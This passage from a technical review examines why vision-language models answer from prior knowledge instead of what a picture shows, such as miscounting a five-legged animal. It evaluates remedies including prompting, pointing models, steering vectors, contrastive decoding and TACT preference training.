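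Vo and colleagues compared the ordinary version of OpenAI's o4-mini with the ChatGPT version, which can run code to crop or zoom in on a picture without being told to. On the largest pictures, accuracy rose only from 23.18% with the ordinary version to 25.08% with the ChatGPT version. The ChatGPT version used its tools on only 29.66% of questions, ranging from 7% for optical illusions to 47% for patterned grids.

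When o4-mini used tools, it was right 52% of the time. The researchers conclude that the tools are highly effective, but o4-mini chose when to use them and may have chosen questions it could already answer. On animals, it used tools for 40% of the questions and was right in only 8% of those cases, so more frequent tool use might do little to improve its leg counts.

### Instructions, examples and hints

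Most simple instructions had little effect on accuracy on VLMBias. Telling the models to ignore prior knowledge and rely only on what is visible raised average accuracy by 1.87 points, and asking them to double-check their first answer raised it by 2.70 points. Telling them to locate each leg and then count the legs one by one raised accuracy on animals from 2.12% to 2.80%. In CounterCount, telling models to expect unusual counts produced a similar gain of about 4 points.

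Giving models examples produced more varied results. Before each animal question, Vo and colleagues showed two models a normal animal and a five-legged one, both correctly labelled. In further versions, they told the models that someone had verified the labels, and then added a hint that the animal they were asking about had an unusual number of legs.

| Prompt | o4-mini, correct | o4-mini, usual number | GPT-4.1, correct | GPT-4.1, usual number |
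|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 0.18 | 97.25 | 9.52 | 79.67 |
| With two examples | 1.84 | 80.51 | 25.27 | 70.70 |
| With "verified" examples | 2.57 | 77.94 | 23.81 | 72.53 |
| With "verified" examples and the hint | 8.30 | 13.04 | 60.81 | 30.40 |

(Per cent of answers about altered animals.)

GPT-4.1 gained 16 points from the examples alone. Its 61% with the hint is harder to interpret, because a model that has seen a five-legged example and read that the next animal is also unusual could answer "five" without counting. Repeating the test on normal animals, where the same hint would be misleading, would show how often that happens.

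With the hint, o4-mini nearly stopped giving the usual number, but only 8% of its answers were right and 79% were other wrong numbers. The prior therefore can't have been the only obstacle to a correct count.

Prompting for a description first worked somewhat better on CDH-Bench. Qwen3-VL-8B got 132 of 285 multiple-choice questions about altered pictures wrong. Ling and colleagues asked those 132 again, telling the model to describe the relevant detail before answering, and it got 35 right. They take this as evidence that the model had visual information it did not use the first time.

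But the prompt's effect wasn't specific to override, since it corrected 28 of the 109 errors that matched the usual answer (26%) and 7 of the other 23 (30%). The researchers also retested the model only on the questions it had got wrong. The new prompt might have made some of its 153 right answers wrong, so the net gain could be smaller than 35 answers.

### Training a model to point

Telling a model to locate each leg made almost no difference, but models trained to give locations did much better. Vo and colleagues tested Moondream and two sizes of Molmo, all of which can mark objects by giving their coordinates. They took the number of coordinates Moondream returned as its count. The three models averaged 36.02% on VLMBias, about twice the average of the five leading models. Moondream has only 2 billion parameters, yet it counted the legs of altered animals correctly 74% of the time. It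 failed on every patterned grid and nearly all the game boards.

The best evidence that pointing itself helps comes from wording the same question in two ways. Molmo pointed on 39% of questions when they began with "How many" and on 63% when they told it to count. Its accuracy rose from 29.5% to 45.3% with the second wording, while the leading models gained only 1.2 points. If the wording affected Molmo only by making it point more often, pointing raised its chance of a right answer by about 65 percentage points on the questions where the wording changed whether it pointed (the 15.8-point gain in accuracy divided by the 24.3-point rise in pointing).

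Pictures of normal animals are needed as a control here too. Every altered animal in VLMBias has one extra leg, so a model that tends to mark one leg too many would do well on them.

### How steering vectors work

Other remedies change the model's internal calculations while it answers. One is the steering vector, the average difference between "this" and "most" questions that Golovanevsky and colleagues used to switch answers in Visual CounterFact. They calculated and applied it as follows:

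1. They gave the model an altered picture, such as the blue strawberry, with the question "What color is this strawberry?" and recorded the vector at the last position in each layer.
2. They did the same with the same picture and a question about most strawberries.
3. They subtracted the second vector from the first and averaged the differences over all the pictures.
4. When the model answered a question, they added this average to its vector at the last position in several neighbouring layers.

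For layer *l* and *D* pictures, the steering vector is

*S*(*l*) = (1 ÷ *D*) × sum of [*h*(*l*, "this") − *h*(*l*, "most")]

where *h* is the recorded vector. The subtraction cancels much of what the two runs share, including the particular object, and leaves the direction that separates a question about the picture from one about the general fact. Reversing the sign steers the model towards the general fact instead.

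Steering towards the picture changed an average of 92.5% of colour answers and 74.6% of size answers from the usual answer to the pictured one. The researchers applied the vectors only to questions that the model had first answered wrongly, so these figures are not accuracy scores for the whole dataset. The figures are also somewhat optimistic because they come from the layers that worked best for each model and task, such as layers 16 to 19 for colour in LLaVA-Next. Steering towards the general fact worked less often for both colour and size, and succeeded in about 42% of size cases.

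The method's clear drawback as a remedy is that it pushes the model towards the picture whatever the question is. With a blue strawberry in view, it would also tend to make the model answer "blue" when asked about strawberries in general. These models already made that error often, and they usually got the colour of "this" strawberry right without steering. Steering should do less harm on normal pictures, where the picture and the model's prior knowledge give the same answer, but the main results don't include normal pictures as a control.

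It may not carry over to other pictures either. Vankadaru and DuTell found that neither changing the model's attention nor adding a direction to its vectors corrected the override on natural photographs. Amplifying attention heads also had only limited success.

### How contrastive decoding works

Contrastive decoding leaves the model's vectors alone and changes the scores from which it chooses its next word. In visual contrastive decoding, which Leng and colleagues introduced in 2023, the model processes the question twice, once with the picture and once with a heavily distorted copy. The scores from the second run mostly reflect the prior, and the method subtracts part of them:

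new score = (1 + *α*) × score with picture − *α* × score with distorted picture

The number *α* sets the strength of the correction. *NoLan* uses a related comparison with the scores the model produces from the text alone.

The same formula applies to the margin, which is positive when the image-supported answer, here "eagle", leads. Suppose "parrot" leads "eagle" by 4 logits when the picture is distorted and by 1 logit when it is clear. With *α* = 1, the new margin is 2 × (−1) − (−4) = 2, so the answer changes to "eagle". If "parrot" still led by 3.5 logits when the picture was clear, the new margin would be 2 × (−3.5) − (−4) = −3, and the answer would remain "parrot".

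Contrastive decoding therefore amplifies whatever effect the picture already had. It can't help much with a five-legged dog if the model never counted the fifth leg. It can also cause errors on normal pictures, where the usual answer is right. Suppose that answer leads by 4 logits without a clear picture but by only 1.5 with one, perhaps because the scene is cluttered. The new lead is 2 × 1.5 − 4 = −1, so the model switches to a wrong answer.

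Ling and colleagues report average accuracies of 49.7% for visual contrastive decoding and 50.5% for *NoLan* on altered scenes from CDH-Bench, CAIT and VLind-Bench, and describe the improvements as limited. But their main comparison doesn't include the same 7-billion-parameter model without either method, so it can't show whether the methods helped or hurt. On CDH-Bench's multiple-choice questions, visual contrastive decoding had a fairly low bias rate of 27%, but another 36% of the answers were wrong in some other way.

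### Training on unusual scenes in text

Ling and colleagues also developed TACT, which trains a model to follow unusual evidence without showing it any pictures. They began with facts such as the usual colour of a strawberry, most of them from photograph labels and databases. To measure how consistently Qwen3-VL-8B gave the usual value, they asked it three versions of a question about each fact, ten times each. If at least 24 of the 30 answers gave the usual value, they replaced it with a rare one, such as pink for the strawberry. Otherwise, they treated the fact as unusual already and left it unchanged.

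A language model then described each unusual scene in 60 to 100 words, and the researchers put this description in the prompt in place of a picture. They discarded the questions that Qwen3-VL-8B answered correctly and had it try the others several times. If some tries followed the description and others followed the prior, the researchers kept one of each as a pair. If every try failed, they took a correct answer from a much larger model when it could supply one.

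Training had two stages. In the first, the model learned to reproduce the answers that followed the description, including the reasoning. In the second, it learned from the pairs through direct preference optimisation, a method that makes a preferred answer more likely relative to a rejected one. The loss for each pair is

loss = −log σ(*β* × [log(*P*₊ ÷ *R*₊) − log(*P*₋ ÷ *R*₋)])

*P*₊ and *P*₋ are the probabilities the model gives the preferred and rejected answers, *R*₊ and *R*₋ are the same probabilities before this stage, and σ(*x*) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*x*)). The loss starts at 0.69. With the team's *β* of 0.1, it falls to 0.63 if the preferred answer becomes twice as likely and the rejected one half as likely. In both stages, the researchers trained only a small set of weights added to the language model and left the image encoder and the connecting network unchanged.

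| Test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Bias rate before | Bias rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDH-Bench, altered, multiple choice | 54.7 | 67.3 | 37.0 | 24.7 |
| CDH-Bench, altered, yes or no | 53.7 | 68.0 | 46.3 | 32.0 |
| CAIT, reversed actions | 70.5 | 87.5 | 28.5 | 12.5 |
| VLind-Bench, altered | 75.7 | 86.1 | 24.2 | 13.8 |
| CDH-Bench, normal | 94.2 | 94.0 | – | – |
| VLind-Bench, normal | 91.6 | 91.9 | – | – |

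(Per cent.)

TACT meets the standard for a remedy better than the other methods. On CDH-Bench's multiple-choice questions, errors other than the common-sense answer stayed at about 8%, so nearly all the new correct answers replaced common-sense ones. Accuracy on normal pictures and on three general image tests changed by at most 0.3 points. The model can't simply have learned to pick the strangest option, or it would have done much worse on the normal pictures. Because the image encoder didn't change, the gain must come from how the language model uses what it receives.

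The gain may be smaller on unfamiliar kinds of conflict. The training categories closely match the subjects of the three tests and include object function, animal behaviour, prey that outsmarts a predator, diet and habitat. The team removed the tests' objects and animals from the training data but kept these types of scene. The main results also don't separate counting from other questions, so they don't show whether TACT would help models count correctly when there is a single extra leg.

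The way researchers ask the questions may matter as much as the training. Before training, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 54.7% on CDH-Bench's altered multiple-choice questions in the TACT study, compared with 42% for the Instruct version in Chen and colleagues' test. On CAIT it scored 70.5%, compared with 38% in the original test. The TACT study labelled CAIT's options with numbers instead of letters, and its prompts may have differed in other ways, such as by asking for brief reasoning. TACT's gains are still meaningful because the scores before and after training come from the same study, but comparing its model with one trained on ordinary scenes in the same format would show how much of the gain comes from the unusual scenes.
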